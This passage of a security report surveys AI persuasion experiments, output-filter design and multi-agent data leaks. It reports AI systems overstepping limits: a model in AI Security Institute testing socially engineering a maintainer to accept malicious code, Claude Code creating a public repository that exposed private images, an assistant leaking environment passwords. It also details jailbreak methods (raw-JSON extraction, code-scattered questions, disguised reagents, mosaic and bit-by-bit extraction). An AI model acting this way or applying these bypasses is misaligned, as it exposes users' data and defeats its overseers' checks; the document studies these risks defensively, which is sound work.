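The coaching let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, but the gap disappeared only when Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write at human length and speed. Debaters had averaged 54 words per reply and taken about a minute and a half, while the unrestricted AI had averaged 294 words and replied almost instantly. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate claims did, and readers mostly could not tell which claims were false.

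In the fourth experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence, but the effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. Among people who answered again five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

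The participants in those experiments had agreed to hear an argument. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested conditions closer to everyday use. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups for eight weeks. The first group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

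Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, which equals 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force its users into a debate.

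Both studies found that an open, sustained conversation can change minds, and the field experiment suggests that such conversations rarely happen by accident. That is reassuring about elections, but less so about an agent at work. The Meta employee had asked for advice on the subject the agent was wrong about, so the agent did not have to wait for the topic to come up or overcome a settled opinion. It also matters less if the persuasive effect fades, since a false belief about a server setting has to last only until someone types the command.

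A trial on household finances is closer to this situation. Gorodnichenko and Heil (2026), in *What Would Jeeves Do?*, surveyed about 4,000 Americans and gave some of them up to five minutes to discuss inflation and their own budgets with an AI assistant. The assistant generally recommended spending less. Its advice changed how people's inflation expectations affected their planned and actual spending, but left their understanding of the economic concepts largely unchanged. The advice may have been sensible, but people who act on advice without understanding the subject any better will find it hard to notice when the advice is wrong.

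### Checks between the advice and the harm

Operators can try to make the text more accurate. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had models argue for or against conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans. The models could raise or lower belief in the theories, but instructing them to give only accurate information made them much less able to raise it, and later corrections reversed the increase in belief. Such an instruction restrains a model that someone has told to mislead, so it would have done little at Meta, where there is no sign that anyone wanted a false answer.

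Showing the source next to the answer lets the reader catch errors. In Gibney's test, the visible email still had the correct amount, so a summary that linked each figure to its place in the message would have exposed the fraud to anyone who followed the link. Many people will not follow it, and a summary saves them time only if they don't go back to the message.

A program can do some of this work, and Gibney recommends comparing the output with the source. A simple version would check that every amount and date in a summary also appears in the text the recipient can see. This would have caught both false details in his first attack but not the missing deadline, and it would miss a false amount copied from a visible fake thread. Technical advice is even harder to check this way, because an answer can quote a manual correctly and still be wrong for the system in question.

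An independent check uses evidence that the adviser did not supply. An accountant can phone the supplier on a number already on file, and an engineer can try a change on a test system or ask the team that owns the live one. A second AI model is a weaker check if it reads the same falsified email or has learned the same mistake. These checks take time, so they make the most sense for decisions that are expensive or hard to reverse.

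The last chance to stop the harm comes when the person makes the change. When an employee widens access to user data, the request goes through software, just as an agent's tool call does, and a program can apply rules to it. The program could require approval from the data's owner, apply the change to a small part of the system first, or reverse it automatically if unauthorised staff begin to gain access. A payment system can likewise hold a large transfer to a new account until a second person agrees. Such rules apply regardless of whether the advice was true or who gave it, so they are the best answer to Meta's point about human advisers. Press accounts do not describe the change the employee made, so it is unclear whether Meta had such a rule that failed.

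Rules like these slow down urgent repairs and move the decision to another person, whom an AI can also influence. *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes an incident in the institute's own testing that summer. A model working on a cybersecurity challenge went beyond its instructions and used social engineering to try to persuade the human maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. The maintainer's review was the permission check, and the model tried to influence it. A second approver is therefore most useful when they test the change themselves instead of relying on the agent's account of it.

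Many decisions don't pass through any such system. A bank can hold a suspicious transfer, but no software reviews a household's decision to cut its spending after a five-minute conversation with a chatbot.

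## A support assistant that revealed its internal state: what output filters can catch

Companies that deploy customer-facing agents usually tell them what not to reveal in the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation, and rely on the model to follow those instructions. *I'll Have a Raw JSON, Please* (El Yadini, 2026) describes how testers from the security company Quarkslab got around such a rule in a client's support assistant by asking for the answer in a different format.

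The testers made more than 200 attempts on the assistant, which ran in the customer's pre-production environment. The first 129 all asked it to say something about itself. Some put the question inside a legitimate request and others imitated debug traces or tool results, but none produced a leak. The testers then stopped asking about the assistant and demanded raw JSON, a format programs use to exchange data as named fields. The first request of this kind failed, but the second, attempt 131, produced a leak.

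In response to further requests, the assistant revealed the names of the agents behind the chat window, the tools and their arguments, the results of its safety classifier, and internal procedures written for support staff, but it never revealed the system prompt. A small script collected the procedures one subject at a time.

To protect the customer, El Yadini demonstrates the attack on a mock assistant for an invented health insurer. The assistant answers normally when a user asks about a claim in prose, but returns the claims tool's raw output when the user asks the same question and demands raw JSON. The mock system runs on GPT-4.1 mini, a small and dated model, because the testers never learned which model the customer used. El Yadini says the demonstration shows how the attack works, not how often it succeeds.

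The assistant needed the tool's result in its context to answer the customer. Its rule covered questions about the assistant, and a request for claim details as JSON is not obviously a question about the assistant. No other program checked the model's reply against what a customer should see.

### Why LangChain was not at fault

The assistant used LangChain, one of the toolkits that Mellafe Zuvic audited. LangChain connects a model to tools, a document store and other agents, and carries messages between them. In the mock system, the flaw is in the insurer's own server program, which sends the customer whatever the model wrote. LangChain could not have decided what to withhold from the customer, because the same JSON would be a correct answer for another program or a developer looking for a bug, and only the insurer knows which of its documents are for staff.

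El Yadini also claims that filtering the output is the only fix that holds. This is persuasive as a criticism of rules in the system prompt, since a leak after 130 failed attempts shows that a run of refusals is weak evidence that the rules work. But filtering is not the only fix, because the developer can remove information the model doesn't need before it runs, as Cartagena and Teixeira did with personal data. A model that writes to customers rarely needs the safety classifier's results or a document's metadata, so both can be removed this way. A filter is still needed for information that the model must use to answer but must not repeat.

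### How filters decide

An output filter lets permissible replies through and replaces any other reply with a permissible one, such as "I am unable to answer". In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) distinguish syntactic filters, which look for particular patterns of characters, from semantic filters, which judge what the text means.

The simplest syntactic filter checks each reply against a list of forbidden strings. The insurer could list its tool names and every sentence of its internal procedures. A pattern can match many strings, so one rule could reject any reply in JSON. That rule would have stopped attempt 131, but the testers could then have asked for the same information in a table.

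Tools that recognise personal data combine pattern matching with other checks. For example, a program can verify the check digit in a payment card number, and a small language model can pick out names and addresses in text. Such a tool can detect an address but cannot determine whose it is or who is reading it. A support agent often has good reason to tell a customer the address on file, so a filter that removed every address would break the service.

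A trained classifier learns from examples of permitted and forbidden text and scores each new text. The operator chooses the score at which to block. The classifier can recognise wordings that nobody listed, but it also blocks some permitted text and lets some forbidden text through.

The operator can also give a second language model the reply and a written policy, and ask whether the reply complies. This needs no training examples, and the operator can change the policy in minutes. But it is slower and costs more, and the text the second model reads can manipulate it. Claude Code's action classifier is shielded from the agent's prose, but a model that checks replies has to read that prose.

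### One secret in four forms

Suppose that the insurer's procedures contain the sentence "Claims under €350 need no receipt." A dishonest customer would like to know this limit. The assistant could reveal it in several ways:

- **Word for word:** it recites the sentence.
- **Paraphrased:** "You won't have to prove anything until the bill reaches three hundred and fifty euros."
- **Encoded:** "Dmbjnt voefs €461 offe op sfdfjqu", in which the customer has asked it to move every letter and digit one place forward.
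- **Split:** the customer asks, in separate chats, whether a claim for a certain amount needs a receipt. If the limit is a whole number of euros up to 1,000, each answer halves the range, so ten answers are enough.

| Form | List of strings and patterns | Personal data recognition | Trained classifier | Second model as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word for word | Catches it | Misses it, since the rule is about nobody in particular | Probably catches it | Catches it if the policy covers claim limits |
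| Paraphrased | Misses it | Misses it | Catches it if the training examples were varied enough | Usually catches it |
| Encoded | Misses it unless the filter decodes the text first | Misses it | May flag it as odd text | May decode it, or block it as unexplained code |
| Split | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it unless the judge sees all ten chats |

The filter can catch the encoded sentence much more easily if it also receives the customer's request, which explains the code. Some newer systems, such as FlowSeal, give the filter the protected records too, which helps it catch paraphrases.

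Neither addition does much about the ten split answers. Each is a reasonable reply to a customer with a claim of that size, and blocking them would mean refusing to tell customers whether they need a receipt. The insurer could cap how many such questions one account may ask. It could also accept that customers will work out the limit, and have its staff check some small claims at random.

### Text that is dangerous to any reader

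The €350 rule is harmless in a staff manual, so whether a filter should block it depends on who is reading. Instructions for making a biological weapon are dangerous whoever reads them, and a filter can classify them without data on where the information came from. Output filters are best suited to this kind of content, and some of their best test results come from it.

Anthropic introduced its system in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). The "constitution" is a written description of permitted and forbidden content. Anthropic generated training examples from it, then trained one classifier to check the user's prompt and another to check the reply as the model writes it. To cover a new danger, Anthropic can revise the description and generate new examples.

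In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found two ways around that design. An attacker could get a forbidden question past the prompt classifier by scattering fragments of it through harmless-looking computer code and having the model reassemble them. The attacker could also have the model disguise its reply, for example by calling chemical reagents "food flavorings", so that it looked harmless to a classifier that had not seen the request.

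Such tricks make the model less useful to the attacker. On a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally but 32.3% under one disguise and 49% under another. Cunningham and colleagues are only slightly reassured by this, because the difference between the two disguises suggests that attackers could find others that reduce the model's performance less.

Their remedy is an exchange classifier, which judges the reply together with the request. It worked better but took 50% more compute to run, so they added a lighter first stage that screens every exchange and passes on only the suspicious ones. In the final version, the first stage is a probe, a simple formula applied to the numbers the protected model computes as it writes. The probe adds almost no compute, and it sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage.

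For each version, paid testers looked for a single method that would get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Cunningham and colleagues counted a method as a high-risk vulnerability if, for more than five of the questions, it got answers at least half as complete as an unprotected model's.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Computing cost, first system = 100 | Production traffic refused |
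|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The final version uses far less compute than the first system, but it is less certain that it is more secure. At the first system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced between three and four vulnerabilities on average. Testers would still have found one or none about 12% of the time by luck, even if the attempts were independent, which they aren't, because people learn from their failures. No tester of the final version found a method that worked on all eight questions. But experts outside the paid programme did find universal methods against the two-stage version without the probe, after much effort and with automated tools.

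Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026) that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. He said they were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in CyberScoop, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026). In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Lotz (2026) describes a separate delay of at least six weeks to the pretraining of a later model.

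Amodei's reasoning implies that a filter with the same miss rate can become inadequate as models become more able to help attackers, because each harmful reply it misses does more damage. The January results also cover only weapons of mass destruction. Filtering help with cyberattacks is probably harder, because network defenders often need the same code as attackers.

### False alarms

Anthropic measured the final system's refusal rate on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, without blocking anyone. The system would have refused 0.05% of queries, compared with the 0.38% Anthropic reported for its 2025 system. The new design accounts for only part of that improvement, since a rebuilt version of the older design refused 0.073%.

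A filter that refuses only one exchange in 2,000 can still make many mistakes when volume is high and real misuse is rare. Suppose a service handles 10 million exchanges a day, of which 100 are real attempts to get help with a weapon. The filter blocks 5,000 exchanges. Even if it catches 90 of the 100 real attempts, the other 4,910 refusals are mistakes, and fewer than one refusal in 50 is correct. The company can reasonably withhold those replies, but it should not close an account because of a single refusal. If it lowers the blocking threshold to catch the remaining ten attempts, it will wrongly refuse more people.

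False alarms also add up over long tasks. If an agent needs 50 exchanges to finish a job and false alarms are independent, a rate of 0.05% per exchange interrupts about 2.5% of jobs, while a rate of 0.38% interrupts about 17%.

The insurer can't expect rates this low. Questions about weapons are rare and differ from most conversations, whereas the insurer's filter has to distinguish confidential sentences about claims from public ones. With 5,000 replies a day and a false alarm rate of 2%, it would block 100 proper answers daily. Staff would soon be under pressure to loosen it.

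### Filtering text as it appears

Chat applications usually display a reply while the model is still writing it. A filter must then either hold the reply back until it is complete, which makes the user wait, or check it in pieces. The filter cannot take back text that the user has already read. SearchLeak, one of the 2026 attacks on Copilot, exploited a race between cleaning a reply and displaying it.

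Judging a reply in pieces also makes a classifier harder to train. Each training example has one label for the whole exchange, but two replies can begin with the same harmless paragraph before one of them turns dangerous. Ordinary training would push the classifier's estimate of harm for that shared paragraph towards 50%. Cunningham and colleagues instead give most weight to the points where the classifier is most confident of harm. It can then rate the opening as harmless without a penalty, but is penalized heavily for confident false alarms.

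During training they also average the probe's score over 16 tokens (the short pieces of text a model writes one at a time), and use a similar running average in operation. Without averaging, one odd token could block a whole reply.

An averaged score suits weapon instructions, which run to many sentences and give the score time to rise. A secret such as "€350" takes only a few tokens, and the user may have read it before the score moves much. For short secrets, an operator would do better to check the complete reply before showing any of it. A filter that only looks for listed strings can use a shorter delay, as long as it holds back at least as much text as the longest string on its list.

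### Limits that better classifiers cannot remove

Glukhov and colleagues prove that no semantic filter that sees only the reply can be fully reliable. They assume that the model can rewrite text in any reversible way the user requests, such as with a cipher. They also assume that a forbidden text remains forbidden after rewriting if the user knows how to reverse the change, since the user then receives the same content.

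The filter might permit a sentence such as "Your claim is being processed." Some rewriting *g* turns a forbidden text into this sentence. The filter has no information about whether the user can reverse *g*, so it must block the sentence to guarantee that it stops the forbidden text. The same argument applies to every other permitted sentence, so the filter must permit either everything or nothing.

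The first assumption often failed in 2023, because models made mistakes with ciphers. But Glukhov and colleagues noted at the time that a model that can run code could satisfy it, and agents now commonly can. The proof is weaker on how the user and the model come to share the method of rewriting. The user normally has to explain it in the request, where a filter that reads requests might notice it. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that their proof does not cover such filters, and Anthropic's exchange classifiers are of this type. The proof also requires a filter to stop every leak, so it counts one that stops 99 in 100 as a failure.

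Glukhov and colleagues also argue that a filter cannot always tell whether a program written by a model is malicious. By Rice's theorem, no procedure can determine for every possible program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. They admit that the theorem does not strictly apply to real computers, which have finite memory, but they point to the long struggle to detect viruses as evidence that the problem is hard in practice.

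Their third argument is the most troublesome for operators because it also applies to filters that read the request. An attacker using what they call a mosaic prompt collects harmless answers and combines them elsewhere into something harmful. One conversation produces a company email asking people to download an attachment, another a function that records keystrokes, and a third a function that sends a file to a server. The three outputs together make a tool for stealing passwords, but no single conversation contains it.

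Even if a filter permits only two replies, an attacker can let one stand for 0 and the other for 1, then ask for a forbidden text one bit at a time in separate conversations. The ten answers about receipts work in much the same way. A filter on requests might flag the strange instructions for encoding bits, but a question about a receipt would give it nothing to flag. The attacker needs to know how to combine the answers, and someone who knows this often has little need of the model.

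Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that for every model M, someone could build a model M′ that runs about as fast and gives harmful replies that no efficient filter could distinguish from M's. This holds even if the filter sees both the prompt and the reply and has more computing power than the model.

Their proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but slow to solve. In the version they use, the solver has to compute

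r^(2^t) mod n,

where n is the product of two large primes. As far as anyone knows, a person without the primes has to square r, then square the result, and so on t times, and extra computers do not help. The puzzle's maker knows the primes and can use them to take a short cut.

A language model normally picks each token at random according to probabilities it computes. M′ instead makes those picks using the digits of a locked message, which look random. Its text therefore reads exactly as M's would, although someone who knew M could recover the digits from it. The message itself is locked in a puzzle that takes too long for any efficient filter to solve.

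In the proof, whether such a reply is harmful depends on an "oracle" that can open the puzzle at once. The oracle represents how things turn out in the world, which neither the model nor the filter has access to in advance. Ball and colleagues give the example of a business plan that cuts costs by subtly steering the company away from certain clients. They also say that an output filter is trivial to build if harm is easy to recognise. So the theorem concerns consequences that nobody can foresee from the text, and has little bearing on a reply that recites a staff procedure.

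Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside a model cannot make it safe, but they prove only that such filters fail for some models, and they acknowledge that the models they constructed behave in a contrived way. A related theorem about prompts is closer to practice. If a filter runs much faster than the model it protects, an attacker can hide a request in a puzzle that the model has time to solve but the filter does not. The attacks that scattered a question through computer code exploited a similar difference, since the model pieced the question together and the prompt classifier had not.

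Neither group's proofs apply to filters that examine the model's internals, as Anthropic's probe does. *The Implications of Linguistic Illegibility for LLM Security* (Mickens, 2026) argues that these filters cannot be completely reliable either, because the concepts researchers read from a model's internal numbers may not reflect how it reaches its output. Mickens recommends keeping such monitors but layering them on top of controls that don't depend on interpreting the model, such as rules fixed in advance about which parts of a system its output may never affect.

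### What the insurer could do

The insurer's most reliable measure is to remove staff-only documents, classifier results and unneeded fields from the customer-facing model's input before any filter runs. Glukhov and colleagues similarly recommend access control, in which the system decides what each user and each source of text may reach, so that a filter's mistakes expose less.

For routine matters, the insurer can restrict replies to approved sentences. The model chooses "Your claim was paid on" and software fills in the date from the customer's record. A request for raw JSON then has no effect, because the customer never sees text the model wrote. A customer can still work out a rule over several answers from which sentences the model chooses, and the assistant will be useless to customers with unusual problems.

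Where the model does need to write freely, filtering replies against a list of internal names and sentences will catch careless leaks with almost no overhead. A judge that sees both the request and the reply will catch many paraphrases and simple codes. Limits on each account and a log that someone reviews can expose the customer who asks about receipts ten times. A determined attacker may still get through, but each of these measures would have made the work harder for Quarkslab's testers, who needed only 131 attempts to get past a rule in a prompt.

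These filters all work on text addressed to the customer. The mock insurer's assistant also has a router and five agents behind the chat window, and a filter on replies does not inspect what they pass to one another.

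## Messages, logs and files inside multi-agent systems: the AgentLeak benchmark

Agents that divide a task have to exchange information about it. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) describes a healthcare system in which a scheduling agent asked a second agent to verify something and included the patient's complete medical record in the message. The appointment confirmation that the scheduling agent sent the user would pass any privacy check on replies.

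El Yagoubi and colleagues built the AgentLeak benchmark to measure how often agents overshare in places that users do not see. An output filter on replies would not catch this oversharing, and neither would a rule about which agents may contact each other.

### How AgentLeak defines and detects a leak

The benchmark has 1,000 scenarios, 250 each in healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. Each scenario includes a task and a vault of private fields, such as diagnoses, account numbers or salaries. The median vault has 29 fields, but the task usually needs only about three, which form the allowed set. Two domain specialists rated every field, and a field was allowed only if both judged that the task definitely or probably required it.

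AgentLeak covers seven channels: final replies, messages between agents, tool-call arguments, tool results, shared memory, logs and saved files. For a vault V and an allowed set A, a channel C leaks if it reveals any field *v* that is in V but not in A. The text may reword the field, so a detector scores how closely the two match and counts a leak when

sim(*v*, content(C)) > 0.72.

The information an agent is allowed to share can differ by channel, so an agent may be allowed to tell another agent something that it must not write to a log.

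AgentLeak applies a stricter standard than the bank example, where Alice's balance leaked because Ben was not entitled to hear it. AgentLeak also counts a field as leaked if the recipient was entitled to it but did not need it. Privacy law calls the principle of sharing only necessary data "data minimisation", and both the EU's data protection regulation and US health privacy rules contain a version of it.

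The benchmark detects leaks in three ways. One method searches for the vault's unique marker strings, and another looks for formats such as payment card numbers. The third uses a small language model, Qwen-2.5-7B, to judge whether a passage reveals a field in other words, for example by mentioning treatment for diabetes instead of the diagnostic code. On 1,000 labelled passages, the marker and format searches together caught 18% of leaks, while all three methods caught 93%.

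### Leak rates in 4,979 runs

El Yagoubi and colleagues ran every scenario on five models, once with a single agent and once with a coordinator that delegated work to a second agent. After they excluded 21 incomplete runs, they had 4,979 pairs to compare.

| Setting and channel | Runs with a leak |
|---|---|
| Single agent, final reply | 43.2% |
| Two agents, final reply | 27.2% |
| Two agents, messages between them | 68.8% |
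| Two agents, shared memory | 46.7% |
| Two agents, any of these three channels | 68.9% |

In 2,076 of the two-agent runs (41.7%), the reply was clean but a message or the shared memory leaked. The reply itself leaked in another 27.2%, so 68.9% of runs leaked somewhere. An audit of the reply alone would therefore miss about 60% of the runs that leaked (41.7 / 68.9). The paper understates this when it says such audits miss 41.7% of violations, because 41.7% is a share of all runs, including those with no violation.

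The totals also show that only about 0.1% of runs leaked without a leak in the messages. Almost every run that leaked in its reply also leaked in its messages, so a monitor on the messages could have flagged nearly all the leaking runs.

Replies leaked less with two agents than with one. Dividing the work may have helped, but the coordinator also had a more structured prompt, which may have shortened its replies. The experiment cannot separate these explanations. An operator who examined only replies would have concluded that adding an agent improved privacy.

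Every model leaked more often in messages between agents than in replies. Claude 3.5 Sonnet leaked least, in the replies of 3.3% of runs and the messages of 28.1%. GPT-4o had the largest difference, with 17.2% for replies and 76.8% for messages, and Mistral Large leaked most, with 47.5% for replies and 96.2% for messages. The share of runs with a clean reply but an internal leak was highest in healthcare, at 62.4%, and lowest in corporate work, at 24.6%.

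Attacks made little difference to how often agents leaked information in their messages. Half the scenarios involved no attack, and agents still leaked in 69.3% of those runs, compared with 70.6% under weak attacks and 66.3% under strong ones.

In a separate test of four agent frameworks without attacks, however, messages leaked in only 28% to 35% of runs. The choice of scenarios or some other part of the set-up probably explains the difference. The paper attributes it to the attacks in the main evaluation, but the breakdown by attack level rules that out. The 68.8% figure is good evidence that oversharing is common, but it does not predict the rate in another company's system.

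### Oversharing and disclosure

These figures count breaches of the minimisation rule, which El Yagoubi and colleagues distinguish from a higher risk of disclosure and from an actual disclosure to someone unauthorised. They accept the objection that nobody outside the system read the messages. For example, if two agents run on the same company's servers with the same permissions, a diagnosis that passes between them has not reached a stranger.

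Giving the verification agent a medical record it doesn't need adds risk. The agent might read web pages, and a prompt injection in one of them could make it leak the record. The agent might also include part of the record in an answer to someone else. Engineers who aren't allowed to open the patient database may still be able to read the record in the message log.

The comparison between one agent and two is also uneven. El Yagoubi and colleagues describe the rise from 43.2% to 68.9% as a 1.6-fold increase in exposure, but they counted one channel for the single agent and three for the pair. A single agent also writes logs and sends data to tools, but the main evaluation covered only replies, messages and shared memory. A smaller test covered tool arguments and logs, and tool results and files appeared only in a demonstration.

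All five models date from 2024, and newer ones may share less. The evaluation also used only English text and one arrangement of two agents. Researchers have since used AgentLeak to test a defence that controls where data can flow.

Detection errors are a smaller concern. The paper calls its rates lower bounds because the language model missed 7.4% of leaks in testing. But the model also wrongly flagged 4.8% of clean passages, so a false alarm is more likely in a run with many passages. An expert who reviewed 100 of the detected leaks confirmed 94, so false alarms probably do not change the overall findings.

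### Private data in reasoning traces

In the smaller test, with 100 scenarios per model, agents sent unneeded private data to tools in 62% to 86% of scenarios. This data appeared in logs more often. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the rates were 74% for tool arguments and 85% for logs. The logs included the model's reasoning, so a private field could appear there even if the model then left it out of the tool call.

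Many current models write a reasoning trace, or working text, before they answer. Green, Gubri and colleagues (2025) examined these traces directly in *Leaky Thoughts*. They gave models invented user profiles with 26 fields each and asked whether it was appropriate to share a particular field for a task such as booking a restaurant. They told the models to write placeholders such as "<age>" in the reasoning instead of the real values.

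The eight reasoning models mostly did not follow that instruction. Private data appeared in 19% to 78% of their traces, depending on the model, and placeholders appeared in at most about 5%. When Green and colleagues increased the reasoning of three models from 175 to 1,050 tokens, answers protected private data about 10 percentage points more often, but the share of traces that used private data rose by about 12 points. The models seemed to reconsider whether to share a value, and wrote it down again while doing so.

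A reasoning trace can spill into the reply. In one case, DeepSeek-R1 refused to reveal a user's age, then resumed its reasoning in the answer and stated that the user was 41. Green and colleagues also extracted reasoning with a simple prompt injection.

Later models have the same weakness. *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (2026) reports that in 3% to 49% of complete replies, protected records appeared in the reasoning but not in the final answer. Turning on reasoning for Qwen3 8B reduced leaks in its answers from 55% to 42%, but the total was 65% when leaks in the reasoning were included. Instructing the models not to repeat personal data in their reasoning made no significant difference. Most of the models reasoned in English and sometimes translated German, French or Italian records, so a filter that searched for the original wording would miss the translations.

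### Screenshots and passwords in public files

Oversharing becomes disclosure when an agent puts a file where outsiders can open it. On 29 September 2026, Glow's *PixelLeak* reported that coding agents had published more than 13,000 internal images from over 300 organisations on GitHub, a service for storing and sharing code. Glow is a security company with an interest in such findings, but the mechanism is simple and Glow reproduced it.

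Developers had asked agents to change how a program looked and attach screenshots for colleagues to review. GitHub lets people attach images through its website but not from the command line, where the agents worked. Many agents therefore put the images in a public repository and linked to them. In Glow's test, Claude Code with the Opus 5 model noted that the project was private and that reviewers would see broken images if it stored the images there. It then created a public repository so that reviewers could see the images and it could still follow the project's other instructions.

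One manufacturer's images showed a utility company's billing records. At a software vendor, more than a dozen agents made the workaround a standing procedure within a week and uploaded over a thousand screenshots and recordings of the product, with descriptions of unreleased features. In 93% of cases, the images were in an employee's personal account, so a search of the company's GitHub account would not find them. Secret-scanning programs did not help either, because they read only text.

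An action gate can help here because creating a public repository is a tool call. A rule that forbids creating public repositories, or that allows uploads only to the company's own private ones, would have stopped most of these leaks without anyone examining an image. A rule that lets the agent use GitHub without such limits would not have stopped them.

Permission checks can themselves cause leaks. When a user of Claude Code approves a command and chooses not to be asked again, the program can save the exact command, including any password in it, to a settings file. The Hacker News' *Claude Code's “Don't Ask Again” File Exposes Passwords and Keys* (2026) reports that the security company Apiiro found 104,185 public copies of this file on GitHub. About 1.1% of the copies contained secrets. Apiiro counted 1,379 secrets, including 379 database passwords. It did not test whether the secrets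 worked, but one company confirmed that its key had been live.

Claude Code adds the file to an ignore list to keep it out of shared code, but the list applies only on the user's own computer and has no effect if the project already includes the file. TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026) had already reported in April that 428 published software packages contained the file and that 33 copies held live credentials.

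Developers often store passwords in environment variables, which are named values that programs on the computer can read. This helps by keeping passwords out of commands, but an agent can read the variables too. *'I leaked secrets'* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding assistant that could not find its configuration file during a routine code review. It read all the environment variables on the machine and leaked live passwords. Over ten sessions, it had repeatedly read entire configuration files when it presumably needed only a few settings.

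### Sending and writing less

The most direct remedy is to give each agent only the fields it needs for its part of the task. In the scheduling example, ordinary software could fill in a fixed form with the patient's name and insurance number, so the verification agent would never receive the diagnosis. Likewise, a tool that returns one named setting gives the model less to leak than one that returns the whole file.

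Telling a model to protect private information does little to reduce leaks inside the system. In a separate set of AgentLeak tests without attacks, a privacy instruction reduced leaks in replies from 48% to 19%, but leaks in internal messages and memory only from 31% to 29%. A filter on the output reduced leaks in replies to 1% but had no effect on internal messages and memory.

El Yagoubi and colleagues then applied redaction to the internal channels. Their program removed vault fields outside the allowed set before a message reached the other agent or shared memory. In 120 scenarios, internal leaks fell from 31.5% to 2.4%, while task success fell from 78.6% to 73.9%. Most of the loss came from tasks in which one agent needed private data from the other. When the researchers banned all sharing of sensitive data in 50 other scenarios, task success dropped to between 35% and 65%.

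A hospital might well accept the smaller loss, but it would first need to write the allowed sets. In the benchmark, specialists decided what each task required. Booking an appointment is common enough to justify that effort, but an office assistant may receive a task that nobody has seen before.

The system can also redact secrets just before it writes a log or file. This works best on secrets with a known format, such as access keys. IT Post's *「次から聞かないで」で鍵まで保存。Claude Codeの設定ファイルから秘密情報2,539件、Apiiroが公表* (2026) reports that Anthropic's head of Claude Code has said the company is considering it for saved commands. Green and colleagues found that agents became less useful when private values were replaced in the reasoning trace while the model was still using it.

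### What auditors lose when logs are stripped

An investigator checking whether the bank's agent told Ben about Alice's account needs a log that distinguishes Alice from Ben. If a program has replaced both names with "redacted", the log no longer shows the error. Logs also help developers repair agents. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), a benchmark for tracing failures in multi-agent systems, treats the inputs and outputs of each step as essential for finding the agent and the step at fault.

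Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this drawback in *Where the Evidence Lives*. They built data-processing workflows with invented customers and introduced faults, such as selecting the wrong customer's records. A diagnostic program received a version of the log and proposed a repair, and the researchers checked whether the repaired workflow produced the right output. They also tested whether someone with a list of 32 possible customers could identify the one in the log.

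| Version of the log | Faulty runs with correct output after repair, of 210 | Runs that exposed the customer's identifier, of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Complete log | 210 | 240 |
| Identifiers removed by pattern | 140 | 163 |
| Private fields removed by name | 140 | 226 |
| Only counts, settings and similar metadata | 115 | 0 |
| Results of comparisons, such as "no row belongs to this customer" | 210 | 0 |
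| Consistent pseudonyms within each run | 210 | 0 |

Ordinary redaction did badly on both measures. It removed the evidence that the records belonged to the wrong customer, so the program found none of the 60 faults of that kind. It also left identifiers in places the rules did not cover, such as an encoded email address in a notification. Pattern redaction made some customers easier to single out, because it removed other people's identifiers and left the requested customer's as the only match.

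Pseudonyms worked because the investigator only needed to know whether two records belonged to the same person. If Alice is "customer 7" and Ben is "customer 12" throughout a run's log, the investigator can still see that customer 12 received customer 7's balance. In another test, a separate program that Xu and colleagues wrote repaired all 42 faulty cases with pseudonyms and 39 with comparison results.

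The zeros in the table apply only to the identifier formats in the test, which the pseudonym program had rules for. Free text would be harder, since a sentence about a rare illness can identify a patient without naming them. An attacker who knew how many records each customer had could also identify the right customer from the counts in the log in 97 of 240 runs, whichever version of the log they received. Removing certain counts from the version with comparison results stopped this attack, and the original diagnostic program could still make its repairs.

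Logs can also reveal a company's methods, much as Quarkslab's testers obtained internal support procedures. Xu, He and Fung (2026) show in *RedAct* that other systems can recover formulas, thresholds and strategies from an agent's log. Their tool rewrites the log to hide these while keeping the evidence an auditor needs.

### Who can read a log, and for how long

A company can restrict the complete log to a small group of investigators and give developers a version with pseudonyms. Access rules for the complete log should be at least as strict as those for the most sensitive data in it. If an agent handles both payroll and travel bookings, everyone who can read its full log can read salaries, including people without access to the payroll system. Keeping a separate log for each task or customer reduces this problem but makes it harder to trace errors that span more than one log.

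Short retention limits how much a thief or a mistaken setting can expose at once, but only for copies the company controls. Apiiro found 734 further secrets that were only in older versions of Claude Code's settings file, usually because someone had deleted the file. Deleting it did not erase the project's history or other people's copies, so the owners of those secrets also need to change them.

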